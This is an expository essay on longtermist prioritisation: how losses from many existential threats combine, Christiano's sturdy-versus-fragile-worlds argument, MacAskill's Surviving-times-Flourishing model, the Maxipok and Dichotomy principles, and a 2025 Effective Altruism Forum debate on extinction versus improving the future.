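A permanent hell that replaces a future with an expected value of 0.1 destroys far more value than extinction would, so it is an existential catastrophe on every definition that includes more than extinction. This is why the Center on Long-Term Risk calls s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering) the worst existential risks. The two categories only partly overlap, however, because extinction causes no astronomical suffering by itself and an s-risk can leave most of humanity's prospects intact.

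Suppose that civilisation settles 10²² star systems, makes most of them wonderful, and fills one in a million with misery. Those 10¹⁶ miserable star systems would be an s-risk. On a linear view that gives suffering 10 times the weight of happiness, the misery reduces the value of the future by at most about a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best feasible future, far too little to count as an existential catastrophe. On a view that puts a low limit on how much good things can add and no limit on how much bad things can subtract, this future is much worse than extinction. Astronomical suffering that ends, like that of the sadist's victims in Greaves's example, counts as an existential catastrophe only on definitions that don't require a permanent loss.

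Greaves's test, which asks whether an event removes more than some large fraction of the future's expected value, also works only if that value is positive. If the value were −0.1 and the fraction were half, the threshold would be −0.05, and an event that changed nothing would pass, because a loss of 0 is greater than −0.05. A pessimist would have to measure the loss another way, for example as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst feasible futures.

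MacAskill counts s-risks under Flourishing, his name for the expected value of the future if humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is therefore an average that includes futures worse than extinction, and it could be negative if there are enough of them.

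## How losses from several threats combine

In 2019, Paul Christiano guessed that failing to align AI reduces the future's expected value by 10%. He also gave AI Impacts a reason to be sceptical of any figure that large. Most things can't destroy that much, he said, because if many things did, there would be no value left. His rough guess was that a hundred such things would leave a thousandth of the value or less.

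If each threat independently removes 10% of whatever value the others leave, a hundred of them leave

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000266

of the original value, or about one part in 37,600. Seven are enough to remove more than half, and 22 remove more than 90%.

Suppose the future still has at least a tenth of the value it would have with no threats. Then at most 21 threats can each remove 10% of the value the others leave. If people can list 1,000 things that might ruin the future, at most about one in 50 can be that bad, so anyone who thinks a particular one is that bad needs evidence.

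This argument only sets a starting point, and Christiano thought the arguments about AI were good enough to move him away from it. The starting point also depends on what is on the list. Someone who counts only technologies that could transform the whole economy may have fewer than 21 entries, in which case the argument sets no limit. The limit is also looser if the future is worth less. If it is worth 5% of what it could be, the low end of MacAskill's best guess for a future in which humanity survives, the limit allows 28 cuts of 10%.

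The disputed premise is that the future has substantial expected value. When Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the interview in his *Alignment Newsletter*, a reader who posts as TurnTrout asked why the future couldn't be "that bleak in expectation". TurnTrout thought there were good general reasons for more hope, but couldn't find any in the interview. Without such reasons the argument is close to circular, since anyone who suspects there are a hundred serious threats will also doubt that the future is worth much.

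### Sturdy and fragile worlds

The reply to TurnTrout appears to be by Christiano, since another participant, Richard Ngo, refers to "Paul's argument". It starts from uncertainty about whether we live in a fragile world, where a hundred things each cut the future's value by 10%, or a sturdy world, where none do. If we give some credence to both, nearly all the expected value comes from the sturdy world, unless we are extremely confident that our world is fragile or a fragile world would start out thousands of times more valuable.

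Suppose the odds are even, and the future is worth 1 in a sturdy world and 0.0000266 in a fragile one. Its expected value is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.0000266 = 0.5000133

and the sturdy world supplies 99.997% of it. For the fragile world to supply half, we would have to think that the chance of living in a sturdy one was only about one in 37,600.

This answers TurnTrout as long as we give sturdy worlds more than a tiny chance. But the probability that our world is sturdy is still 50%. Rafael Harth, another reader of Rohin Shah's summary, objected that the reply was about where value comes from and gave no reason to think our world is sturdy. The fact that we are still here gives no reason either if most of the danger comes from technology that nobody has built yet, because both kinds of world would look the same today.

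Another commenter imagined someone falling from a 90-storey building. The person will almost certainly die, and most of their remaining chance of survival comes from the possibility that there is a net below. If they can do something that would help only if there is a net, they should do it, but they shouldn't conclude that there probably is one.

Ngo accepted the argument as a guide to action, but he wanted summaries of Christiano's views to make clear that the probabilities in them were "value-conditioned", meaning that they weight each possible world by its value as well as its likelihood. A participant answered that such weights aren't probabilities and shouldn't be called that. In the example, a sturdy world has a weight of 99.997% and a probability of 50%, so someone who mistook the weight for the probability would expect disaster almost never instead of half the time.

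Christiano's original claim is more defensible than it first looks, because his 10% was a change in expected value. Suppose each of the hundred threats in the fragile world, including AI, carries a 10% chance of losing everything. The overall chance of losing everything is then almost 50%. But making AI perfectly safe would raise the value of the fragile world only from 0.0000266 to 0.0000295, and the expected value of the future by about three parts in a million. As Christiano said, no single threat reduces expected value by anything like 10%.

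People should not necessarily focus on the sturdiest worlds either. A commenter called Ofer pointed out that if a sturdy world turns out well whatever anyone does, we should ignore it when deciding what to do. Ofer's more promising case is a world with one great danger, which destroys 10% of the future's value if civilisation takes it seriously and 90% if it doesn't. Taking the danger seriously gains 0.8 of the future's value in that world, while removing one of the hundred threats in the fragile world gains about 0.000003. People should therefore act as if they live in the world with one danger, unless it is hundreds of thousands of times less likely than the fragile one.

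In this form, the argument helps decide where to direct effort. It favours plans that need only a few things to go right and counts against spending a career on one of a hundred problems when any one of them would be fatal. The product model of moral mistakes has the same implication. But the argument gives no reason to think that disaster is unlikely, or that AI in particular is safe.

### Why losses do not add

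Three independent threats that each remove 10% of the future's value leave 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of it, so together they remove 27.1%. Adding the three losses gives 30%, which is too high because it counts some of the value more than once. For example, value already lost to a nuclear war can't be lost again to a pandemic. With twelve such threats, the sum would reach 120%, but about 28% of the value would remain.

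The gain from removing one threat depends on whether others remain. If a threat that destroys 10% of the future's value is the only one, removing it raises that value from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 0.1. If two other threats of the same size remain, removing it raises the value only from 0.729 to 0.81, a gain of 0.081. Later extinction risk reduces the benefit of surviving this century in the same way.

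The effect is small when each threat would reduce the future's value by 10%, and very large when the threats are severe. The table shows what would happen if people removed three equally severe threats one after another.

| Loss from each threat alone | Value with all three | Gain from removing one | From removing another | From removing the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
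| 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When Rohin Shah posted his summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader imagined a more severe case in which ten "death stars" arrive in turn and each cuts the Earth's expected value by 90%, from 100 to 10, then to 1, and so on. The reader argued that many things can each do terrible damage without bringing the total to zero. That is true, but ten of them would leave a ten-billionth of the original value, so the example is another description of a very bleak world and doesn't show that we live in one.

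A second reader supposed that AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war would each be certain to destroy the future if nobody worked on it. Solving all three problems would then save everything, but solving only one or two would achieve nothing. The reader compared this with the "O-ring" theory of economic development, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which a product is valuable only if workers do every step well.

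In this case, each group would be wrong to stop work because its own efforts look worthless. The value of working on AI safety depends on how likely other people are to deal with the diseases and the weapons. If they probably will, AI safety could be worth nearly the whole future. It is worth very little on its own if they almost certainly won't, and the first priority may then be to persuade more people to work on the other two threats. The reader therefore took Christiano's remark as a reason to make sure someone is working on every threat, not as a reason for people well suited to AI safety to leave it.

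Dividing a combined loss among the threats that cause it is harder than calculating it. Three 10% threats together remove 27.1 points. Assigning each threat the loss it would cause alone gives a total of 30 points, while assigning each the gain from removing only that threat gives 24.3. One way to make the shares add up is to introduce the threats in some order, so that they remove 10, 9 and 8.1 points, and then average each threat's loss over all possible orders. Each threat's share is then about 9.03 points. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide the proceeds of joint work.

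Suppose one threat destroys 50% of the future's value and another 10%, for a combined loss of 55%. Their Shapley values, which divide the total loss fairly between them, are 47.5 and 7.5 points. But Shapley values are a poor guide to what one more project would achieve. If nobody is going to deal with the larger threat, eliminating the smaller one gains only 5 points, so a person choosing what to work on should use 5 rather than 7.5.

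### Threats that share a cause or exclude each other

The arithmetic above assumes that the threats are independent. The next table again uses three threats, each with a 10% chance of destroying all the future's value, and changes only how they are related. The figures are invented.

| Relation between the threats | Chance of losing everything | Gain from removing one threat |
|---|---|---|
| At most one can happen | 30% | 10 points |
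| Independent | 27.1% | 8.1 points |
| Shared cause | 17.5% | 2.5 points |
| All happen or none does | 10% | 0 points |

If at most one of the threats can happen, their losses add up. For example, a human dictator and a misaligned AI can't both have permanent control of everything. But the gain of 10 points assumes that the future goes well whenever people prevent a threat that would otherwise have occurred. If preventing an AI takeover would leave a dictator in charge half the time, and the dictator's future is also worth nothing, the gain is only 5 points. This matters for any plan to control AI by putting a few people in charge of it.

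To model a shared cause, suppose there is a 20% chance that the world's institutions are incompetent. If they are, each threat has an independent 50% chance of occurring, and if they aren't, none occurs. Each threat then has the same 10% chance overall as before. With incompetent institutions, the chance of escaping all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the overall chance of losing everything is 0.2 × 0.875 = 17.5%. Removing one threat reduces this only to 15%, because if institutions are incompetent, there is still a 75% chance that at least one of the other two occurs.

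Making the institutions competent would remove the whole 17.5%, seven times as much as removing one threat. But reforming the world's institutions could easily be more than seven times as hard as preventing one kind of disaster, so the larger benefit isn't enough to decide which to work on.

With a hundred threats instead of three, each with a 10% chance of destroying the future's value, the loss in this example would rise only to about 20%. So even someone who is sure that the future has high expected value can't infer that few threats have a 10% chance of ruining it. Uncertainty about whether the world is sturdy or fragile has the same effect, because learning that one threat is real makes it more likely that our world is fragile and that the others are real too.

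Shared causes have the opposite effect on safeguards, where a single success is enough. Christiano told AI Impacts that any of several things could prevent an AI disaster: there may be no real problem, ordinary effort may solve it, researchers may work out a full solution on paper in advance, or people may decline to build systems that destroy what they value. If four such safeguards each had an independent 50% chance of failing, all four would fail only about 6% of the time.

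But Christiano acknowledged that incompetent people are more likely both to fail to solve the problem and to fail to agree not to build the dangerous system. Suppose each of the four safeguards fails 20% of the time in a competent world and 80% of the time in an incompetent one, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each safeguard still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail rises to about 21%. Christiano also thought that safeguards too weak on their own might be enough together, which would lower the risk. For example, a partial solution on paper could make the problem easy enough for ordinary effort to solve the rest.

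## Comparing catastrophe with a mediocre future

People who want to raise the future's expected value can try to prevent catastrophes, or they can try to improve the futures in which no catastrophe happens. MacAskill compares the two by treating expected value as a product:

expected value = Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if it does, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, which MacAskill describes as close to his own views, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible. Ending all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every future that avoids catastrophe as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36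 times as much.

The first four rows of the table use MacAskill's illustrative percentages. The last two use figures that a critic might choose.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from ending all catastrophe | Gain from perfecting the surviving futures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
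| 10% | 10% | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 80% | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |

Preventing all catastrophe would raise the future's value to the Flourishing percentage, while perfecting the surviving futures would raise it to the Surviving percentage. Improving surviving futures therefore gains more whenever Surviving is higher than Flourishing. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely puts Surviving at 10%, so they should see equal gains if they accept MacAskill's 10% for Flourishing. To rank preventing catastrophe higher, a critic has to expect surviving futures to be very good, perhaps because value has a low upper limit or because later generations would correct their mistakes.

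The largest ratios are a little misleading. Between the first row and the third, the ratio grows from 36 to 9,801, but the gain from perfecting futures grows only from 72 points to 98. Most of the change comes from the other gain shrinking from 2 points to 0.01. MacAskill suggests that people who take the extreme ratios seriously may have a higher expected ratio than their middle guess, but they should average the gains rather than the ratios. With equal credence in the first and last rows, the average gain is 41 points from perfecting futures and 21 points for the other gain, a ratio of about 2, while the average of the two ratios is about 18.

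Nobody can end all catastrophe or make every future perfect, so smaller steps matter more. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, raising Flourishing to 12.5% adds as much value as ending all catastrophe. From the same starting point, raising Flourishing by one percentage point adds 8 times as much value as raising Surviving by one. The ratio rises to 36 when comparing a 1% cut in the shortfall in Flourishing with a 1% cut in the risk of catastrophe, because the shortfall is 90 percentage points and the risk is only 20. Choosing between these last two comparisons requires some idea of how hard each kind of progress is.

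### Where the two percentages come from

Forecasters have at least tried to estimate the chance of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which an event counted as a catastrophe if it killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would happen by 2100 and a 6% chance that humans would go extinct by then. The medians for generalist forecasters with strong track records were 9% and 1%. Both groups answered before ChatGPT was released. In a 2023 survey of about 2,800 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control.

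None of these figures measures Surviving. The 20% figure is too broad, because humanity could recover from most wars or diseases that killed a tenth of the population. The extinction forecasts are too narrow, because they leave out permanent dictatorships and AI takeovers that people live through. If extinction were the only near-total loss, Surviving would be 94% for the median expert and 99% for the median generalist. Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe implies about 83%, and Samotsvety's 25% for AI takeover alone implies at most 75%. With Flourishing at 10%, the ratio is 27 if Surviving is 75% and 891 if it is 99%.

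Personal guesses vary even more, from under 1% to about 90% in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Moorhouse thought the chance that all intelligent life from Earth, including AI systems, dies out this century was much less than 1%. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return for such an extinction at 1–5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause in AI development, put the chance that misaligned AI wipes out the biosphere this century at about 90% unless governments enforce a pause.

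No surveys or forecasting record support the estimates of Flourishing. MacAskill bases his 10% on arguments that near-best futures are a narrow target and that people probably won't converge on it. In the five-factor model of moral mistakes, the average future was worth between 5% and 55% of the best one, excluding the version with a negative factor. If Surviving is 80%, that range means perfecting the surviving futures would gain between about 3 and 76 times as much as ending catastrophe. On a bounded view where almost any decent civilisation comes close to the maximum value, Flourishing might be 99%. Ending catastrophe would then gain 19.8 percentage points, and perfecting the surviving futures only 0.8.

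The comparison also depends on the boundary between the two factors. In a supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell count a loss as near-total if events by 2100 practically guarantee a future worth within 0.1 points of extinction. By this test, many AI takeovers would count as survival. If human control is worth 10 points and AI control is worth a fifth of that, which is the middle of Greenblatt's range, a takeover leaves a future worth 2 points, twenty times the cut-off.

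Suppose there is a 25% chance of such a takeover and no other danger. Surviving is then 100%, and Flourishing is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2%, or 8%. Preventing the takeover would raise Flourishing by 2 percentage points, so it would count as work on Flourishing. A high ratio in the table is therefore not by itself a reason to move from AI safety to something else. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that their boundary between Surviving and Flourishing can be unintuitive, but they could not find a better one.

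### The worlds that need saving

The model treats Surviving and Flourishing as separate, but they are connected if, as Trammell argues, worlds that need saving tend to have worse futures. He and MacAskill illustrate this with two equally likely states of the world. The risk of existential catastrophe is 2% and Flourishing is 19% in the well-run state, compared with 38% and 1% in the badly run state. The averages are 20% and 10%, as in the first row of the table.

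Now suppose people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The chance that they live in the badly run world is

(0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 95%

so the future they have saved is worth 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, instead of 10%. Ending all catastrophe in both states would gain 0.38 points, about a fifth of what the simple product suggests. Perfecting the surviving futures would gain about 185 times as much.

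The percentages are invented, and the worlds at greater risk could instead be the ones with more valuable futures if they survive. MacAskill and Trammell consider the possibility that computers could do far more with each calculation than they do now. AI might then become dangerous very quickly, which would make takeover more likely, but the same efficiency would let a surviving civilisation create more value. They think the first argument, that riskier worlds have less valuable futures, is stronger, but admit that this is debatable. That argument is also weaker for dangers that depend more on luck or physics than on bad government, such as an asteroid.

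### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Concentrating entirely on preventing existential catastrophe, as Bostrom's Maxipok rule suggests, seems odd if we could gain so much by improving futures that avoid catastrophe. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* turns this into a precise assumption called Dichotomy. Under this assumption, nearly all the probability lies close to either zero value or some very high value, and nothing people do can move the future anywhere else.

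Low Flourishing alone does not refute Dichotomy. A figure of 10% could mean that every surviving future is worth 0.1, or that one in ten is worth 1 and the rest are worthless. In the second case, a defender of Maxipok could say that the worthless futures are existential catastrophes too, including those that a prosperous civilisation brings about by moral error. Only 8% of all futures would then avoid such a catastrophe, and those could not be improved. Someone following Maxipok would work to prevent moral errors as well as pandemics. The rule is open to challenge only if people can also make futures moderately better or worse.

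MacAskill and Assadi separate these effects by comparing an action with a baseline in which the same time or money goes to waste. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript x marks the action and b the baseline. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the change in expected value is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

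They call the first term existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is trajectory impact, which comes from changing the value of the futures that avoid it.

Their hypothetical world government, which ends a 1% risk of extinction but makes the whole future 5% less valuable, has effects of both kinds. With the value of the future without either harm set at 1, the existential impact is

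(1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01

and the trajectory impact is

1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

The government therefore lowers expected value by 0.04. It would be worth having if the extinction risk were above 5%, or if the harm to the future were below 1%.

The example also shows that Dichotomy supports Maxipok only if the differences people can make within each group of futures are small compared with the value of reducing the risk of catastrophe as much as they can. If they can reduce that risk by only one percentage point, the difference between a future worth 0.95 and one worth 1 is five times as important as the reduction, even though both futures are very good.

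Defenders of Dichotomy can appeal to convergence on a near-best society, to a low ceiling on value, or to one use of resources being vastly better than any other. MacAskill and Assadi reject these defences and add two objections that apply more generally.

First, different groups may divide the future's resources among themselves. Suppose some groups put their share to the best possible use and the others create nothing of value. If value is linear in resources, raising the share that is used well from 30% to 31% adds 1% of the best possible future's value, as much as removing a 1% extinction risk from that future. If value has a low ceiling, a small share might be enough for a near-best future, unless other groups use theirs to create suffering.

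Dividing the future among a great many groups could make its value more predictable. If each of 1,000 equal groups had an independent 10% chance of using its share well, the future would almost always be worth between 0.07 and 0.13. Survival before the division would then matter much more than luck afterwards. But if better education or fairer rules for dividing space raised every group's chance to 20%, the future's expected value would double.

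The second objection is that nobody knows enough about these questions to be confident in Dichotomy. Suppose someone gives Dichotomy a 50% chance of being true, and otherwise thinks the value of the future is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They would then see a 40% chance that the future is worth between 0.1 and 0.9, so moderate improvements deserve attention.

This conclusion would fail if the best futures were, say, a thousand times better if Dichotomy is true than if it is false, because all the futures in which it is false would then look nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi think this could happen on the view that the best uses of resources are vastly better than others, but only with methods of comparing moral theories that let ever more extreme theories dominate.

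### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

MacAskill and Assadi test a demanding version of Maxipok. It requires that, in the decisions most important for the long run, any action with nearly the greatest possible overall impact also has nearly the greatest possible existential impact. They suggest 90% and 88% of the maximum as possible thresholds. One important exception is enough to refute this version.

But Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, so it can have exceptions. People deciding what to work on need to know whether it leads to better choices than the alternatives. It might, even if Dichotomy is not strictly true, provided that most permanent changes for the worse destroy over 90% of the future's value. Existential catastrophe would then include most of the losses worth preventing, though an even division of space between a good civilisation and a worthless one would still be an exception.

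MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing Maxipok with a search for "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%. These include existential risks, as well as the rights of digital minds and the rules for settling space. Governments could, for example, temporarily ban claims on other star systems or require countries to renew major treaties at intervals. The category includes important choices that Maxipok leaves out, but it is less useful for deciding which to tackle first. MacAskill and Assadi show that there could be better actions than those Maxipok recommends, but not that people who abandon the rule will find them.

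### The debate of March 2025

From 17 to 23 March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated and voted on whether one more talented person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction than by improving the futures in which "we" survive. In *Existential Choices Debate Week*, a collection of posts about the debate, MacAskill warned that "our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI systems, so most work against AI takeover counted as improving the futures in which "we" survive. He expected few people who understood this to vote for reducing the chance of extinction.

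Many voters interpreted the question differently. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with the statement because he thought AI risk, which he considered the top priority, was mostly about the value of futures in which "we" survive. William Kiely ignored the official definition and agreed fairly strongly. Tremlett, who organised the debate, then suggested that a takeover by AI systems without moral value should count as extinction after all. The final vote is therefore poor evidence of how many people would prioritise preventing catastrophe, though the voters' reasons are still useful.

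Several voters accepted that improving futures might be more important but doubted that anyone could do it. A user called Buck thought it probably mattered more but that extra effort on it would achieve much less. In Tremlett's symposium, Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, raised the familiar worry that changes to values and institutions, unlike extinction, could fade over time. His first instinct was that extinction this century is at least as likely as lock-in. MacAskill thought lock-in was quite a bit more likely.

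Tremlett argued that preventing extinction is preferable because nearly every moral view supports it, and because people who try to shape the future may impose ideals that their descendants find terrible, as we would find many ideals from a century ago. Kenneth Diao replied that if future people are likely to have such bad values, the case for ensuring they exist is also weaker. Moral disagreement is a better argument against building one particular utopia than against all work on Flourishing. Delaying irreversible decisions, or stopping anyone from taking permanent control, leaves later generations free to reject our ideals.

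Preventing extinction also has broader support, because even people who don't care what happens in distant galaxies want to live. Rival governments would find it much easier to agree not to build weapons that would kill everyone than to agree on whose values should govern space. OscarD observed that this makes preventing extinction more tractable but leaves work on values more neglected, so an extra person may achieve more by working on values.

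### Can anyone improve Flourishing?

MacAskill thinks neglect matters more than the shortage of allies. To illustrate the hidden demand for safety, he uses the US government's figure of roughly $10 million for the value of preventing one death. With some 330 million Americans, cutting the chance of a disaster that kills them all by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $3.3 trillion. No similar demand exists for using distant galaxies well. Christopher Clay and Tremlett doubted the calculation because officials designed the $10 million figure for much smaller decisions. The calculation does show that people have a strong interest in survival, but not that governments would pay anything close to $3.3 trillion.

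Others questioned how neglected the future's quality is. When Derek Shiller said that few people were thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future, OllieBase answered that nearly every political movement tries to improve society. Shiller replied that most assume the world will keep working much as it does now, and that far fewer are planning for a world where AGI is common. This reply supports the narrower claim that particular problems, such as the rights of digital minds, are neglected.

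MacAskill and Trammell guess that the shortfall in Flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk of catastrophe, and 10 to 100 times as neglected. They also think tractability rarely differs between problems by more than a factor of about 100. If each doubling of effort solved 10% of an ordinary problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the effort, for the same progress. Taken literally, their guesses would make work on Flourishing at least ten times as high a priority as work on catastrophe, even if it were 100 times less tractable. But they claim only that the two are of comparable priority, and they say the argument is most likely to fail on tractability.

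One country or company can stockpile masks, pay for research on lamps that kill airborne germs, or fund alignment research. Giving rights to AI systems or dividing up space would usually require laws, and often international agreements that go against the interests of people now in power. Some of these decisions may also come long after the first dangerous AI systems appear, when AI could do much of the work and today's proposals may be irrelevant. If superintelligent AI arrives within a few years, new fields of research may not have time to produce anything useful.

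On the other side, MacAskill and Trammell recall that work on AI takeover once looked hopeless to them, with almost nowhere to work or donate. Years of research and new organisations changed their minds. This shows that a field can become tractable, but they chose the example after it had succeeded, and much of the progress depended on having real AI systems to study. Early work on digital minds might also benefit as AI systems improve, but rules for other galaxies would be much harder to test.

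Cotton-Barratt noted that much of the practical work affects both factors. jackva, another forum user, thought the debate might be counterproductive, because few projects clearly serve only one of the two aims and publicly weighing extinction against other losses could alienate people who would support efforts to prevent extinction. The model can still help in choosing between versions of the same project. If Surviving is at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, a way of training AI that raises each by 0.1 percentage points gains 0.01 points of value through Surviving and 0.08 through Flourishing. A version that raises only Surviving, by 0.2 percentage points, gains 0.02.
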